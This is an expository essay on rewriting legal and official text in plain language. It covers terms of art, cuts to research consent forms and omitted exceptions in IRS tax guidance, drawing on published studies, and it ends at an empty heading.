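A term of art is a word or phrase with a special meaning in a particular field. Lawyers often defend such terms by saying that courts have settled what they mean. Benson (1985) rejected this defence, along with the claim that legalese is precise, but lawyers still use it. Jeremy Telman, a law professor, told Scientific American (*Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*) that a drafter who changes wording already tested in court is "rolling the dice" on how a judge will read the new version. Martínez answered that if the old wording were bulletproof, perhaps nobody would have challenged it. That answer misses part of Telman's point, because the lawsuit may be what settled the meaning.

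The US Constitution's ban on "ex post facto" laws shows how a synonym can change a law's meaning. Law Gazette mentions "ex post facto" among the phrases that the 2022 study would simplify. In a contract it may mean only "after the fact", but in the Constitution its meaning is narrower. In *Calder v. Bull* (1798), the Supreme Court held that the ban covers only criminal laws, so it did not apply to a Connecticut law that reopened a dispute over a will. A plain-language Constitution that banned "retroactive laws" would therefore mislead taxpayers, because Congress can sometimes pass a retroactive tax.

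Plain words can still express the ban on ex post facto laws. After a person has acted, Congress may not make the act a crime, treat it as a more serious crime, increase the punishment, or make conviction easier by changing the rules of evidence. This is much longer than the Latin term, but a reader can compare it with an actual law.

Even an official restatement can lose a condition. A Massachusetts jury instruction quoted by Northeastern University (2019) explains that a claim is proved by a preponderance of the evidence if the evidence gives jurors "an actual belief" in its truth. A version that begins "Simply stated" requires only that the claim be more probably true than not. That difference mattered in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), where a bus had forced a driver off course at night and the defendant was the only company licensed to run buses on that street. The Massachusetts high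 court held that favourable odds were not enough without an actual belief that the bus was the defendant's. Jurors who heard only the simple version might well have found for the driver. Simple words could have kept the condition, as in "You must actually believe it, not just think the odds favour it."

Several findings support the view that drafters can express legal concepts without difficult syntax. In an experiment by Martínez and colleagues, 80 lay people wrote either a law against a crime or a description of such a law for foreign tourists. The laws contained more centre-embedding, even though the required content was the same. Severance, Greene and Loftus (1984), in *Toward Criminal Jury Instructions that Jurors Can Understand*, reworded instructions on reasonable doubt, criminal intent and prior convictions, and judges rated the new versions positively. Siebörger and Adendorff (2011),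 in *Can contracts be both plain and precise?*, asked a senior advocate whether three plain versions of a lease extract had the same legal force as the original. There were differences, but the researchers concluded that small changes would remove them. They also warned that plain versions may be harder for experts to read.

The lawyers' ratings from 2023 are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, on Adams Drafting, Adams pointed out that two versions with the same meaning should be equally enforceable, so asking lawyers about enforceability is like asking whether the earth is flat. The sample excerpts he examined also left out disputed phrases such as "time of the essence" and "indemnify and hold harmless", which many lawyers would hesitate to give up. The excerpts' legalese was also unusually dense. One term, "inter se", appeared in only 21 contracts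 among recent US securities filings, while "negligence" appeared in 3,742. If the other excerpts were similar, the study may overstate how much plain English would improve ordinary contracts.

The case for untangling sentences is therefore strong, at least where comprehension is the aim. Replacing a term of art is riskier, so a drafter has to decide phrase by phrase. "Time is of the essence" can give one party the right to cancel if the other is late, and replacing it with "Please be punctual" would remove that right. "If you deliver even one day late, we may cancel" would preserve it, though a cautious drafter could keep the old phrase and put the explanation next to it. Adams's examples also weaken the claim that terms of art have settled meanings, because the phrases he chose regularly lead to disputes.

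### Signs that a rewording has changed the meaning

The usual fix for centre-embedding is to split the long sentence, but this can separate a condition from part of what it governed. Suppose the drafter has corrected the heating clause so that the landlord now pays. Each of the following changes would make that clause or a neighbouring one wrong again, without making either harder to read.

| Original | Rewording | What changes |
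|---|---|---|
| The landlord pays if the tenant did not misuse the system **and** reported the fault within seven days. | The landlord pays if the tenant did not misuse the system **or** reported the fault within seven days. | A tenant who wrecks the boiler and reports it the same day gets a free repair. |
| The landlord must repair the heating and replace worn carpets, **unless** the tenant caused the damage. | The landlord must repair the heating. The landlord must replace worn carpets **unless** the tenant caused the damage. | The exception no longer covers the heating. |
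| The tenant **must** report a fault within seven days. | The tenant **should** report a fault within seven days. | A duty looks like advice, and a tenant who reports on day ten may not expect to pay. |
| The landlord must repair the **heating system**. | The landlord must repair the **boiler**. | The defined term included radiators and pipes, so a leaking pipe is no longer covered. |

Small words such as "and" and "unless" are easy to overlook when rewording a sentence, so it helps to test both versions on specific cases. For example, a tenant who misuses the boiler but reports the fault at once pays under the original wording in the first row, but not under the reworded version. Defined terms need the same check wherever they occur, because replacing "heating system" with a synonym for variety may change who pays for a leak.

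## Shortening a document: evidence from consent forms

Someone who cuts 20 pages to three has to decide what readers can do without, whereas someone who untangles a lease clause can keep every condition in it. Trials of consent forms, which volunteers read and sign before joining medical research, offer plenty of evidence on such cuts. The forms for late-stage trials of COVID-19 vaccines averaged more than 8,000 words, according to *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have tested shorter versions since at least 1969, but they have measured comprehension rather than error detection.

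### The START trial

The largest comparison took place inside START, a trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment. START randomly assigned volunteers whose immune systems were still fairly strong to start HIV medicines at once (the early group) or wait (the deferred group). *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) compared START's standard form of 5,927 words with a concise one of 1,821, a cut of almost 70%. Its writers simplified sentences, removed repetition and used tables and bulleted lists, but the reading level fell only from grade 10.3 to 9.2. Sponsors and ethics committees worried about giving volunteers less information.

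Grady and colleagues randomized whole clinics so that no clinic's staff had to work with both forms. Seventy-seven clinics used the standard form and 77 used the concise one. Of the 4,429 people who signed, 4,229 answered a questionnaire right afterwards that included 16 comprehension questions.

The main question was how the researchers would decide which group a participant joined. The options included "what each participant wants", what the researchers thought best for each person, and the correct answer, "a random method like flipping a coin". Among readers of the standard form, 82.0% answered correctly, compared with 80.2% of readers of the concise form. After adjustment for differences between clinics, the estimate favoured the concise form by 0.75 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.7 to +5.2. This interval ruled out a loss of 7.5 points, the threshold the researchers had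 set in advance for calling the concise form no worse.

Readers of each form answered a median of 13 out of 16 questions correctly, and the two groups were equally satisfied with the consent process. Fewer readers of the concise form found it too long (10.7% against 19.2%). The only sign of harm was that Asian participants scored an average of 1.2 points lower on comprehension with the concise form. No other ethnic group showed a significant difference.

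### What the concise form left out

Grady and colleagues published the risk sections of both forms, which are 616 words long in the standard form and 211 in the concise one. The standard section lists the risk that someone at home or at work will notice the medicines and realize that the volunteer has HIV. The concise section omits it. The omission would not matter to many volunteers, but someone who has told nobody about the infection might refuse to take part because of that risk.

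The concise section also left out part of the explanation of drug resistance. In the standard version, volunteers learn that resistance may leave fewer medicines to choose from later, when the risk of disease is high, and that nobody knows whether either approach will lead to resistance to more medicines over time. The concise section only lists resistance as a possible risk of early treatment, so a reader could think researchers already knew which group would have the bigger problem.

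Equal quiz scores can't show whether these losses matter, because a missing fact can lower a score only if a question depends on it. The START result does show that the cuts did little or no harm to what volunteers knew about the quiz topics, which included the study's purpose, procedures, risks and benefits. To learn whether the missing sentences mattered, the researchers would have had to ask about them directly and find out whether that information would have changed anyone's decision.

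The volunteers had also talked to staff before they answered. At nearly half the clinics, staff usually spent an hour or more explaining the trial. A conversation that long could leave both groups understanding the trial equally well, whichever form they received, especially if many volunteers only skimmed it.

Cuts can also hide mistakes, though nobody planted any in the START forms to test this. Rewriters usually cut repetition first, but repetition sometimes reveals an error. Suppose page 3 of a long form says volunteers' travel costs will be refunded, and page 17 mistakenly says they must pay their own. An attentive reader may notice the conflict and ask about it. If a rewriter mistakes the two passages for duplicates and keeps only the second, the short form will contain the error without the conflict that could have revealed it.

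### Other trials of shorter forms

Other studies found results similar to START's. Davis and colleagues (1998), in *Informed Consent for Clinical Trials*, gave 183 adults either a cancer research group's standard form, written for college graduates, or a simplified one at a seventh-grade level. The simplified form was easy to read for 97% of its readers, compared with 75% for the standard form, but understanding hardly differed, at 58% and 56%. In Stunkel, Benson and colleagues (2010), *Comprehension and Informed Consent*, 138 volunteers for an early-stage drug study read either Pfizer's standard form or a concise one, and the two groups' average comprehension scores were about the same. Volunteers who had joined for the money understood the study better than the others.

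A trial at a children's hospital in Montreal, published in 2026, also found no clear gain. Parents of children on the wards had a day to read a form for an invented diabetes study, then answered 25 questions without it. The simplified form was 45% shorter, but its reading level barely changed, partly because the province requires about 1,400 words of legal text that researchers may not edit. Among the 135 parents who read the whole form, 55.7% of the simplified group and 46.2% of the standard group got at least three quarters of the answers right. Chance could easily produce a gap that size with so few parents. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of 20 points, so it could have missed a smaller but worthwhile benefit.

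Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*, did find a gain in comprehension. They simplified four sections of a consent form for a colorectal cancer trial, lowering the reading level from grade 12.3 to 8.2, and tested 192 adults in Georgia on both versions with true/false questions. The average score rose from 9.15 to 10.53 out of 15, or 0.68 standard deviations. About 53% of readers improved and 15% did worse. One reason for caution is that the same people took both tests, so practice on one could affect the other. Another is that the published averages for the four sections add up to 9.15 for the original but only 9.69 for the simplified version, so the real gain may be less than half the reported one.

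The simplified section on the study's purpose also shows how a shorter text can go wrong. It leaves out the tumour biopsy and two scans mentioned in the original but still explains who will supply the drugs, which would matter much less to most people deciding whether to join. It also turns the "standard-of-care" drug, the one doctors normally use for the disease, into "the drug you usually get". A patient who has never taken that drug might be puzzled, or might conclude that the trial is meant for somebody else. However, the simplified section adds the useful fact that doctors have not used the two drugs together for this disease.

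Emanuel and colleagues compared consent forms of three lengths. They shortened a 21-page form that Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a stroke-prevention trial to 14 pages, and wrote a three-page form based on a summary template from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A panel of 334 US adults imagined that they were patients considering the trial. Each read one form on screen, without being able to turn back, and answered 14 questions from memory.

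Readers of the medium form did best, answering 79.3% of questions correctly, compared with 69.3% for the short form and 65.7% for the long one. The difference between the short and long forms was not significant. The short and medium forms were both at about a sixth-grade reading level or slightly below, so the ten-point gap between them is probably due more to content than to sentence difficulty. Readers of the short form were much better than readers of the long one at naming the drug's most common risk (57.3% against 31.1%), so they must have lost marks on other questions. Readers of the short form were also the most likely to want more information about study procedures, yet 96% of them felt well informed, the same share as for the medium form.

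| Trial | Words | Reading grade | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grady and colleagues | 5,927 → 1,821 | 10.3 → 9.2 | 82.0% → 80.2% (question on randomization) |
| Davis and colleagues | Not reported in the abstract | 16 → 7 | 56% → 58% |
| Montreal parents | 8,110 → 4,459 (English version) | 11–12, almost unchanged | 71% → 71% |
| Feinberg and colleagues | 416 → 203 (purpose section) | 12.3 → 8.2 | 61% → 70% |
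| Emanuel and colleagues, medium form | 7,080 → 3,941 | 10.7 → 6.0 | 65.7% → 79.3% |
| Emanuel and colleagues, short form | 7,080 → 1,376 | 10.7 → 5.3 | 65.7% → 69.3% |

The START and Montreal forms became much shorter but hardly easier to read, and comprehension stayed the same. The clearest gain came from a revision that cut 44% of the words and lowered the reading level by nearly five grades. But in the trial by Davis and colleagues, a drop of nine grades produced almost no gain, which doesn't fit the explanation that plainer sentences help and very deep cuts undo some of the benefit.

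### Why the results differ

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent, including 22 that used improved forms. Only nine of the 22 raised understanding significantly, but a pooled analysis of eleven studies of improved forms found an average gain of 1.73 standard deviations. A gain that large would put the average reader of an improved form ahead of about 96% of people who read the original.

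The average is hard to believe. It covers only studies that reported their scores in a usable format, and only one of the excluded form studies had a significant result. Results also varied widely across the pooled studies. The average gain was 2.23 standard deviations in simulated consent, where people only imagine joining a study. In real consent it was 0.57, based on three studies, and the interval included zero. Gains were also smaller when a member of the research team was present (0.33 standard deviations, against 2.6 without one).

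Conversation probably explains part of this. A real volunteer can ask a nurse, but in a simulation the form is often the reader's only source of information, so its quality has a large effect. Simulations may also make people read more carefully than patients do. Emanuel and colleagues put a timer on each page and told their readers that the study would assess comprehension.

High starting scores leave less room for improvement. More than four in five START volunteers understood randomization with the standard form, and about half the Montreal parents had finished university. But high starting scores can't explain the result of Davis and colleagues, whose readers understood little more than half of either version.

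Schooling strongly affects scores but seems to have less effect on how much simplification helps. In START, 73% of people who had not finished high school answered the question on randomization correctly, compared with 93% of those with postgraduate education. The difference between the two forms did not vary significantly with education. Feinberg and colleagues likewise found that simplification helped strong and weak readers about equally.

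The choice of quiz questions can favor either the long or the short form. If a question is about how often volunteers must give blood and the short form omits the schedule, its readers can only guess. But if every question is about something both forms cover, the short form has an advantage, because its readers have fewer other facts to remember. A fair quiz needs both kinds of question, scored separately.

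### Misunderstandings that survive

About one in five START volunteers joined without understanding that chance would decide their treatment, whichever form they had read. In the stroke study, 29% of those who read the three-page form got the question on randomization wrong. Patients are used to doctors choosing their treatment, and many expect a trial to work the same way, a belief ethicists call the therapeutic misconception.

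A reader can know how a trial assigns treatments and still expect to benefit personally. In *Consent to research participation*, a study of about 280 German pupils, 87% rated a consent form easy to understand, and 84% knew how participants would be assigned to the drug or a placebo. But 58% believed that the study medication would help them get better, and only 33% chose the intended answer, that they would gain nothing personally.

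Cutting words does little to correct a mistaken belief that readers bring with them. "You will get one of two treatments" is short and true, but a volunteer who expects the doctor to choose will find nothing in it that contradicts this. A longer version does contradict it: "Your doctor will not choose your treatment. Chance will decide, even if one treatment might suit you better."

*Linguistic Strategies for Improving Informed Consent in Clinical Trials* (Krieger, Neil and colleagues, 2017) tested explanations of randomization on 500 people with a recent cancer diagnosis. Some read a plain explanation. Others read the same text with about 55 extra words comparing randomization to a coin toss, or to the chance of having a boy or a girl. Participants answered questions about whether the doctor's preference, the patient's preference or the patient's health determines the treatment. Higher scores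 on a five-point scale meant a firmer rejection of these ideas. Readers of the plain text scored 3.77, those given the coin toss comparison 3.83 and those given the baby comparison 3.82. A control group scored 3.16.

The control message in Testing Treatments' *Linguistic strategies for improving informed consent in clinical trials* mentions a "randomized clinical study" without explaining the term. The plain text's advantage therefore shows that an explanation is better than none, but not that plain wording is better than technical wording.

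On average, the comparisons added nothing to the plain text. But among people who found health information hardest to use, the baby comparison scored 0.46 points higher than the plain text. Among those who found it easiest, the coin toss scored 0.45 points higher than the baby comparison. Both differences were only just statistically significant, but they suggest that the readers who most need a simple form may sometimes need more words.

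The comparison used to explain randomisation can also cause trouble. *Trial participants' self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets* found a strong dislike of references to gambling and luck, which one participant called "very insensitive". Replacing the coin with a computer avoids the reference to gambling but can create a new misunderstanding. *An observational study showed that explaining randomization using gambling-related metaphors* analysed 73 recordings of recruitment conversations in five British trials. Some patients who heard that a computer would allocate treatments assumed they would get the one that was "best for them". Recruiters rarely explained why the trial needed random allocation unless a patient asked.

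### Key information first

Since 2018, the Common Rule, which covers most research that US federal agencies conduct or fund, has required consent forms to begin with key information, as Hill and colleagues (2025) explain. This opening must be concise and help people see why they might or might not want to take part. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance included the template that Emanuel and colleagues adapted, and they still described the guidance as a draft in March 2026.

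Emanuel and colleagues point out that when researchers put a short summary in front of a standard consent form, participants routinely ignore the full form. *Is ‘Informed Consent’ an Oxymoron?*, an interview with the communication researcher Evan Perrault, describes an online study with a 71-word consent form and an option to learn more. About 15% of participants said they appreciated the option, but none of them used it. For readers like these, a risk left out of the summary is in effect missing from the form, so whoever chooses what goes in the summary decides nearly everything they will read.

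Small additions to that opening may reduce understanding. *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research* tested three versions of a key-information page for an imaginary trial of standard treatments. With the original page, 44% of readers understood randomization. A revised page raised this to 59%, but adding financial information to the revised page lowered it to 46%. The financial details may have drawn readers' attention away from randomization. They may still be worth including, since some people can't join a trial without knowing what it will cost them.

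### Deciding what to cut

A shorter form can also change how many people agree to join. ILCN, a lung cancer news site, describes a trial in which 240 people with cancer read a form of either 2,000 or 6,000 words. Of those who read the short form, 84% were willing to join, compared with 73% of those who read the long one. Some may have been more willing because the short form was less tedious, while others may have missed a risk that would have put them off. In the stroke study, fewer readers of the short form than of the long one thought they would probably take part (18.6% compared with 29.1%), though that difference could be due to chance.

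Agreement rates therefore can't show whether a cut was good. Rewriters can instead start from the decisions a volunteer has to make and work out which facts the volunteer needs to make them.

1. **List the decisions.** A START volunteer had to decide whether to join and, later, whether to stay. In between, the volunteer had to know which other medicines to mention to the doctor and how to avoid infecting other people.

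2. **Ask likely volunteers what would change their minds.** Tamar Krishnamurti and Nichole Argo had 118 people with severe asthma review sections of a consent form, and used their judgments to write a new one. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the new forms were 86% shorter and patients understood them equally well. An average rating of importance can still bury a fact that matters greatly to a few people, such as the risk that a housemate will notice HIV medicines. The people consulted should therefore include some in unusual circumstances, and one good reason from one of them should be enough to keep a line.

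3. **Sort the original line by line.** Facts that could change a decision stay in the main text, along with instructions the volunteer must follow. Details that someone might look up later, such as the drug's supplier, can go in an appendix, on the assumption that few people will open it. Before deleting a repeated passage, the rewriter should compare it with the other one and ask the research team about any conflict.

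4. **Add what readers are likely to get wrong.** For randomization, patients and researchers in a British project, *Co-design of resources to support researchers*, settled on a short list. Volunteers need to know how many groups there are, how the trial allocates people to them and why it uses chance. They also need to know how the treatments differ and whether anyone will tell them which one they are getting.

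5. **Test the cuts as well as the text.** After people have read the short form and decided whether to join, the testers show them the passages that the rewriter removed and ask whether they would now decide differently. If someone who had agreed to join START changes her mind on learning that her family might find the pills, that sentence goes back in.

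## Deciding which exceptions to leave out: evidence from tax guidance

Taxpayers often read official guidance alone, whereas a volunteer who wonders about something missing from a consent form can ask the research team. Any exception the tax authority leaves out still applies, so someone can follow the short version exactly and file an incorrect return. US tax guidance is good evidence on this problem because anyone can compare it with the published law, and a recent survey tested what people conclude from its actual wording.

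The legal scholars Blank and Osofsky (2017), in *Simplexity*, used the term "simplexity" to name a government's practice of explaining complicated law in clear and simple terms without pointing out the complications or changing the law to remove them. Only Congress can simplify the tax code itself, so the people who write guidance for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, have to work with the law as it is. In 1998 Congress ordered the IRS to report every year on what makes the law complex, but *Simplicity Lost* (Blank and Osofsky, 2022) found that the IRS had not kept up these reports since the early 2000s.

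### How plain guidance departs from the law

Osofsky (2016), in *Smart Takes*, describes how IRS publications depart from the law by presenting disputed law as settled, adding the agency's own gloss, and leaving out parts of the law, including exceptions. Cauble (2019) notes that the IRS might omit details, caveats and exceptions to keep its publications short.

Osofsky illustrates the IRS's gloss on tax law with a pizza shop owner who pays $6,000 to repair plumbing after a flood, about twice the shop's usual yearly plumbing bill. Treasury regulations generally require a business to capitalize the cost of improving its property, which means it can't deduct the whole cost at once. An IRS publication describes improvements as "generally major expenditures" and gives new plumbing as an example. After reading this, the owner would probably not deduct the repair. But the regulations contain no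 "major expenditure" standard, and some of their examples suggest the owner could deduct it.

In two of Blank and Osofsky's other examples, leaving out parts of the same statute can mislead people in opposite directions. Under section 213(d)(9) of the Internal Revenue Code, cosmetic procedures generally don't count as medical care, so taxpayers can't deduct them. They do count if necessary to correct a deformity resulting from a congenital abnormality, an accident or trauma, or a disfiguring disease.

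The IRS's online Interactive Tax Assistant asks taxpayers about their situation and then gives an answer. Anyone who asks about artificial teeth learns that they are "a qualified deductible expense". That is right for someone who has lost teeth and can't chew, but an aspiring model who replaces healthy teeth to look better gets the same answer, even though she isn't entitled to the deduction. If she claims it and is audited, she will owe the tax with interest and perhaps a penalty.

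The second example is teeth whitening, which the tool describes as "not a deductible expense". A cancer survivor whose chemotherapy discoloured her teeth may be entitled to the deduction, though the law is unclear. In 2003 the IRS ruled that people could not deduct whitening for teeth discoloured by age. It observed that no disfiguring disease or treatment had caused the discolouration, which suggests that chemotherapy might make a difference. But it also found that the discolouration was not a deformity. The tool omits this uncertainty, so a survivor who relies on it may pay more tax than she owes.

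Both answers suit most people who look them up, but the omission introduces an error for the model and perhaps for the survivor.

### What people concluded from real guidance

*Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* (Cauble, 2026) tested these two examples and two others on 2,191 US adults. Each person read about one taxpayer and was given either extracts from an IRS publication, screenshots of the online tool, or an invented helpline call based on the tool's questions. They then said how they thought the law treated the taxpayer, how sure they were and why.

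The table gives the results for the publication and the tool. The first two conclusions are wrong. The law is uncertain on the last two, so they may be wrong.

| Taxpayer | Wording in the IRS publication | Conclusion at odds with the law | Publication readers | Tool users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a refrigerator in a raffle and has it sent to a friend | "If you refuse to accept a prize, don't include its value" | She owes no tax on it | 43% | 29% |
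| Gets artificial teeth to look better | "You can include … the amount you pay for artificial teeth" | She can deduct them | 47% | 91% |
| Whitens teeth discoloured by chemotherapy | "You can't include … amounts paid to whiten teeth" | She can't deduct it (possibly wrong) | 78% | 95% |
| Has breathing difficulties and leaves a smoky city on a doctor's advice | The trip must be "primarily for, and essential to, receiving medical services" | She can't deduct the trip (possibly wrong) | 77% | 53% |

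The gap between 47% and 91% for artificial teeth is the clearest sign of the effect an omission can have. The tool gave no information about cosmetic procedures, while the publication extracts had a separate section on them.

Even so, nearly half of the publication's readers reached the wrong conclusion. Many had read both sections and decided that the one on artificial teeth took priority because it was more specific. One pointed to a section "JUST for artificial teeth". This reasoning is sensible, and courts use a similar principle to interpret contracts. In the whitening case, the publication referred readers to the section on cosmetic procedures, but 78% still concluded that the survivor could not claim. One reader reasoned that if whitening had an exception, the IRS would have mentioned it there, as it had for cosmetic surgery. When guidance gives some exceptions, readers may assume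 that it gives all of them.

The raffle case shows how an exception, here the one for refused prizes, can mislead people it doesn't cover. The winner never took the refrigerator home, so many readers thought she had refused it. But tax law treats choosing who gets a prize as receiving it and then giving it away, so "refuse" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. The tool's answer began with "The prize or award is taxable" and mentioned refusal only further down, and fewer of its users made the mistake.

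Tool users also did better on the medical trip, if the deduction is allowed, but some may have been right for the wrong reason. The publication warns that a doctor's advice doesn't make a trip for general health deductible. The tool puts this warning inside a long question, which some people took to mean that a doctor's advice was required. Fourteen gave the answer that made the tool deny the deduction, then concluded that the patient could claim it anyway. The same misreading would lead someone whose doctor had only recommended a relaxing holiday to claim a deduction that the law clearly doesn't allow.

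Cauble checked people's conclusions against the law, whereas a comprehension quiz would have checked them against the text. But respondents were not asked whether the guidance itself was wrong, so the survey did not measure error detection. The survey also had no group that answered without guidance, and none that saw the exception in the same sentence as the rule, so the results can't show how many people would have made the same mistakes anyway.

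Readability had little to do with whether people answered correctly. The raffle extract was at about a seventh-grade reading level, yet 43% of its readers misjudged the tax. People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Depending on the group, 53% to 75% of those whose conclusions were wrong or possibly wrong felt very or extremely confident, compared with 53% to 76% of those who were probably right.

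### Why an omission is hard to catch

Contradictory statements can't both be true, and a false statement may conflict with something the reader knows. But when a writer leaves out an exception, the remaining sentences still agree with each other and may all be true in most cases. The model who reads that artificial teeth are deductible knows why she replaced hers, but nothing on the page suggests that the reason matters. The patient who read the knee letter, by contrast, could tell from the word "left" which fact to check.

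The tool's questions may make users even less likely to suspect the gap. One person in Cauble's survey expected that any caveat about artificial teeth would have led to "additional clarifying questions". On average, though, tool users were no more confident than the publication's readers.

Checking a second source may not help, because other sources often repeat the IRS. Osofsky found the agency's simplifications in tax software and in training materials for tax professionals. Cauble (2026), in *Channels of Tax Law (Mis)Information*, collected tax information from mortgage lenders, car companies, drugstores, debt collectors, employers and others, many of whom repeat what the IRS has published. A taxpayer who finds the same statement in three places may think it is confirmed, even if all three copied it from the same IRS page.

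*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people notice omissions. Each of the 800 participants saw an image and a short description of a social situation, along with an AI model's moral verdict and step-by-step reasoning. Some of the explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed a step that mattered to the verdict and hidden the gap, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that appeared in neither the image nor the description. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

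| Explanation | Share of readers who reported an error | Discriminability (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | — |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |

The last column shows d′, calculated from the published percentages with the usual formula, with the clean explanations as the right claims. By this measure, readers were about half as good at spotting a missing step as at spotting the other errors.

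Automatic scores for the same explanations help explain the difference. Contradictions lowered a score for internal consistency by about one standard deviation, but omissions hardly changed it (0.03). Omissions changed a different score, which compared each edited explanation with the complete version, by 2.38 standard deviations. The omissions were therefore easy to find by comparison with the original, but participants did not have the original.

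AI models also caught omissions least often of all the errors. Across six models, detection ranged from 30% to 68% for omissions and from 70% to 94% for contradictions. Detection also depended heavily on the instructions. One model caught 31% of the omissions when Park and colleagues asked only whether an explanation contained an error, and 79% when they defined the three kinds of error for it. It wrongly flagged 20% of clean explanations both times. When they told it to look specifically for a missing premise, it caught 90% of the omissions but wrongly flagged half of the clean explanations.

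Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. When explanations used phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% of readers reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. These figures appear to include explanations without errors, so confident wording may have made readers more willing to accept any explanation, correct or not. "You can't include" and "is taxable" are also confident phrases, but nobody has tested whether softer wording would help taxpayers notice a missing exception.

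Moral judgments about images differ greatly from tax law, and the missing steps were parts of an argument rather than exceptions to a rule. Some participants may also have had good reason not to report a missing step, if they thought it was too obvious to need stating. But participants could look at the image, and a direct question prompted them to search for errors. Taxpayers usually have neither advantage, so they may well notice even fewer omissions.

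### Who bears the cost

Blank and Osofsky (2022) argue in *The Inequity of Informal Guidance* that simplified guidance puts people without advisers at a disadvantage, whichever way it errs. If the guidance is too generous, the IRS can ignore it in an audit, because only formal law such as statutes and regulations binds the agency. If it is too strict, people who read nothing else pay the extra tax. An adviser would consult the formal law and tell the model not to claim, but might tell the cancer survivor that she had a reasonable case. A reasonable claim usually avoids a penalty even if it fails.

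Many people don't realize how little protection the guidance gives them. In the two survey cases where the guidance was too generous, 41% and 48% of respondents expected the taxpayer to avoid a penalty. She might, because the IRS can consider her honest reliance on it, but she can't count on that. In the two cases where the guidance was possibly too strict, just over half thought she would get extra time to correct her return, though she almost certainly would not.

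Information from businesses can add to the disadvantage, and Cauble found that much of it was less accurate for people with lower incomes. The real estate company Redfin told first-time buyers in a guide that many of them could get tax "credits" for mortgage interest on loans under $1 million. A 2017 law had reduced the limit for most new loans to $750,000, and the benefit is a deduction, which is worth less than a credit of the same size. The deduction is worth nothing to households that take the standard deduction, as most lower-income households do. In 2018, 37% of homeowners had a mortgage but only 18% claimed the deduction. A family that counts on a tax saving it won't receive may borrow more than it can afford.

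The evidence on who relies on official guidance is less clear. In a 2017 IRS survey, slightly under 60% of people with incomes below $20,000 were very likely to use the helpline, compared with slightly over 40% of those with incomes above $50,000. The pattern was almost exactly reversed for the IRS website. Blank and Osofsky want the IRS to study how reliance varies with income, race and other characteristics.

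There is better evidence that the consequences are unequal. One study estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, so the same overgenerous sentence is more likely to cost them money. Education doesn't seem to offer much protection, since graduates and non-graduates in Cauble's survey did not differ significantly in how often they reached the wrong conclusion in any of the 12 groups.

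### The case for leaving exceptions out

Most people who ask about artificial teeth need a quick yes. The IRS publication on medical expenses is 27 pages long, and the research on consent forms suggests that many readers would never reach an exception on page 20. Sending people to the statute would be worse. In an experiment Cauble describes, accounting students answered questions faster and more accurately when they used a commercial explanation of a tax provision than when they used the provision itself. Cauble does not claim that simplified guidance does more harm than good, and the raffle case shows that removing an irrelevant exception can prevent mistakes.

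An interactive tool can avoid part of this trade-off by asking about an exception before answering. Cauble suggests that the IRS tool could find out whether a dental procedure was cosmetic and, if so, whether an exception applies. Someone with missing teeth would answer one more question, while the model would get a different answer. The questions should be about facts, such as "Did you have this done only to improve your appearance?", because asking users what counts as "qualified medical care" would leave the legal analysis to them.

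### Flags, links and protection for readers

Printed guidance can't ask readers questions, so Osofsky suggests that the IRS mark its own simplifications with a red flag, and that an outside body such as the Government Accountability Office review the flags. A flag would have to be specific to be useful. The IRS's general guide to income tax already warns that it "does not cover every situation", which is true of nearly every line and doesn't help readers decide which ones to doubt. The cancer survivor would know that the line may be wrong for her if its flag read "Different rules apply if disease or injury damaged your teeth". AI checkers improved when they were given definitions of the kinds of error to look for, which gives some support to this idea, though those definitions were much more general than such a flag.

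Blank and Osofsky also consider adding references to the formal law. These would help advisers and confident readers, but most taxpayers who followed a link to section 213(d)(9) couldn't easily use the text they found. Links in AI explanations have the same problem. The whitening result is another reason for caution, because that page already had a cross-reference to a plain English explanation.

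A third approach is to protect people who relied on the guidance. The IRS announced in 2021 that reliance on its published answers to frequently asked questions can count as a defence against penalties. The tax lawyer Desmond (2021) points out in *The Potential for Tax Enforcement Through Subregulatory Guidance* that this does not help taxpayers when the guidance is unfavourable to them, because they have paid too much and there is no penalty to waive. They need extra time to reclaim the money, and Cauble supports giving it to them. But extra time helps only people who discover the mistake, and guidance that omits an exception gives them little reason to suspect one.

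### When an exception has to stay

To decide whether to keep an exception, a writer can imagine a reader it applies to who has only the simplified text. The exception has to stay if this reader would reach the wrong answer, lose something hard to recover, and see nothing to prompt a second look. If few people need the exception, it can go in a flag or a follow-up question instead of the main sentence, but rarity alone is not a reason to remove it.

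The line on teeth whitening fails this test. The cancer survivor reads that she can't deduct the cost, stops there, and may lose the money for good once the deadline for correcting her return passes. A better version would be: "You can't deduct teeth whitening. If disease, injury or medical treatment discoloured your teeth, the rules are less clear, so ask a tax adviser before you give up the deduction." This adds about two dozen words and doesn't make the law sound more settled than it is.

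A simplified explanation can leave out some exceptions to a rule but should keep others. The tax on prizes has an exception for awards that recognize achievements in fields such as science or the arts, if the winner passes the award on to charity. An answer about raffles can leave that out, because winning a raffle is not an achievement of this kind. The exception for refused prizes should stay, but worded so that the raffle winner can't mistake it for her own case: "If you turn down a prize and don't choose who gets it instead, you don't owe tax on it."

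The writer should then test the new wording on people the exception covers and people it doesn't. Some volunteers could play the cancer survivor and others someone with coffee stains, with half of each group reading the old line and half the new one. If the new line leads more survivors to claim the deduction but also leads people with coffee stains to claim it, it needs another draft.

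## Putting risks and uncertainty into plain terms

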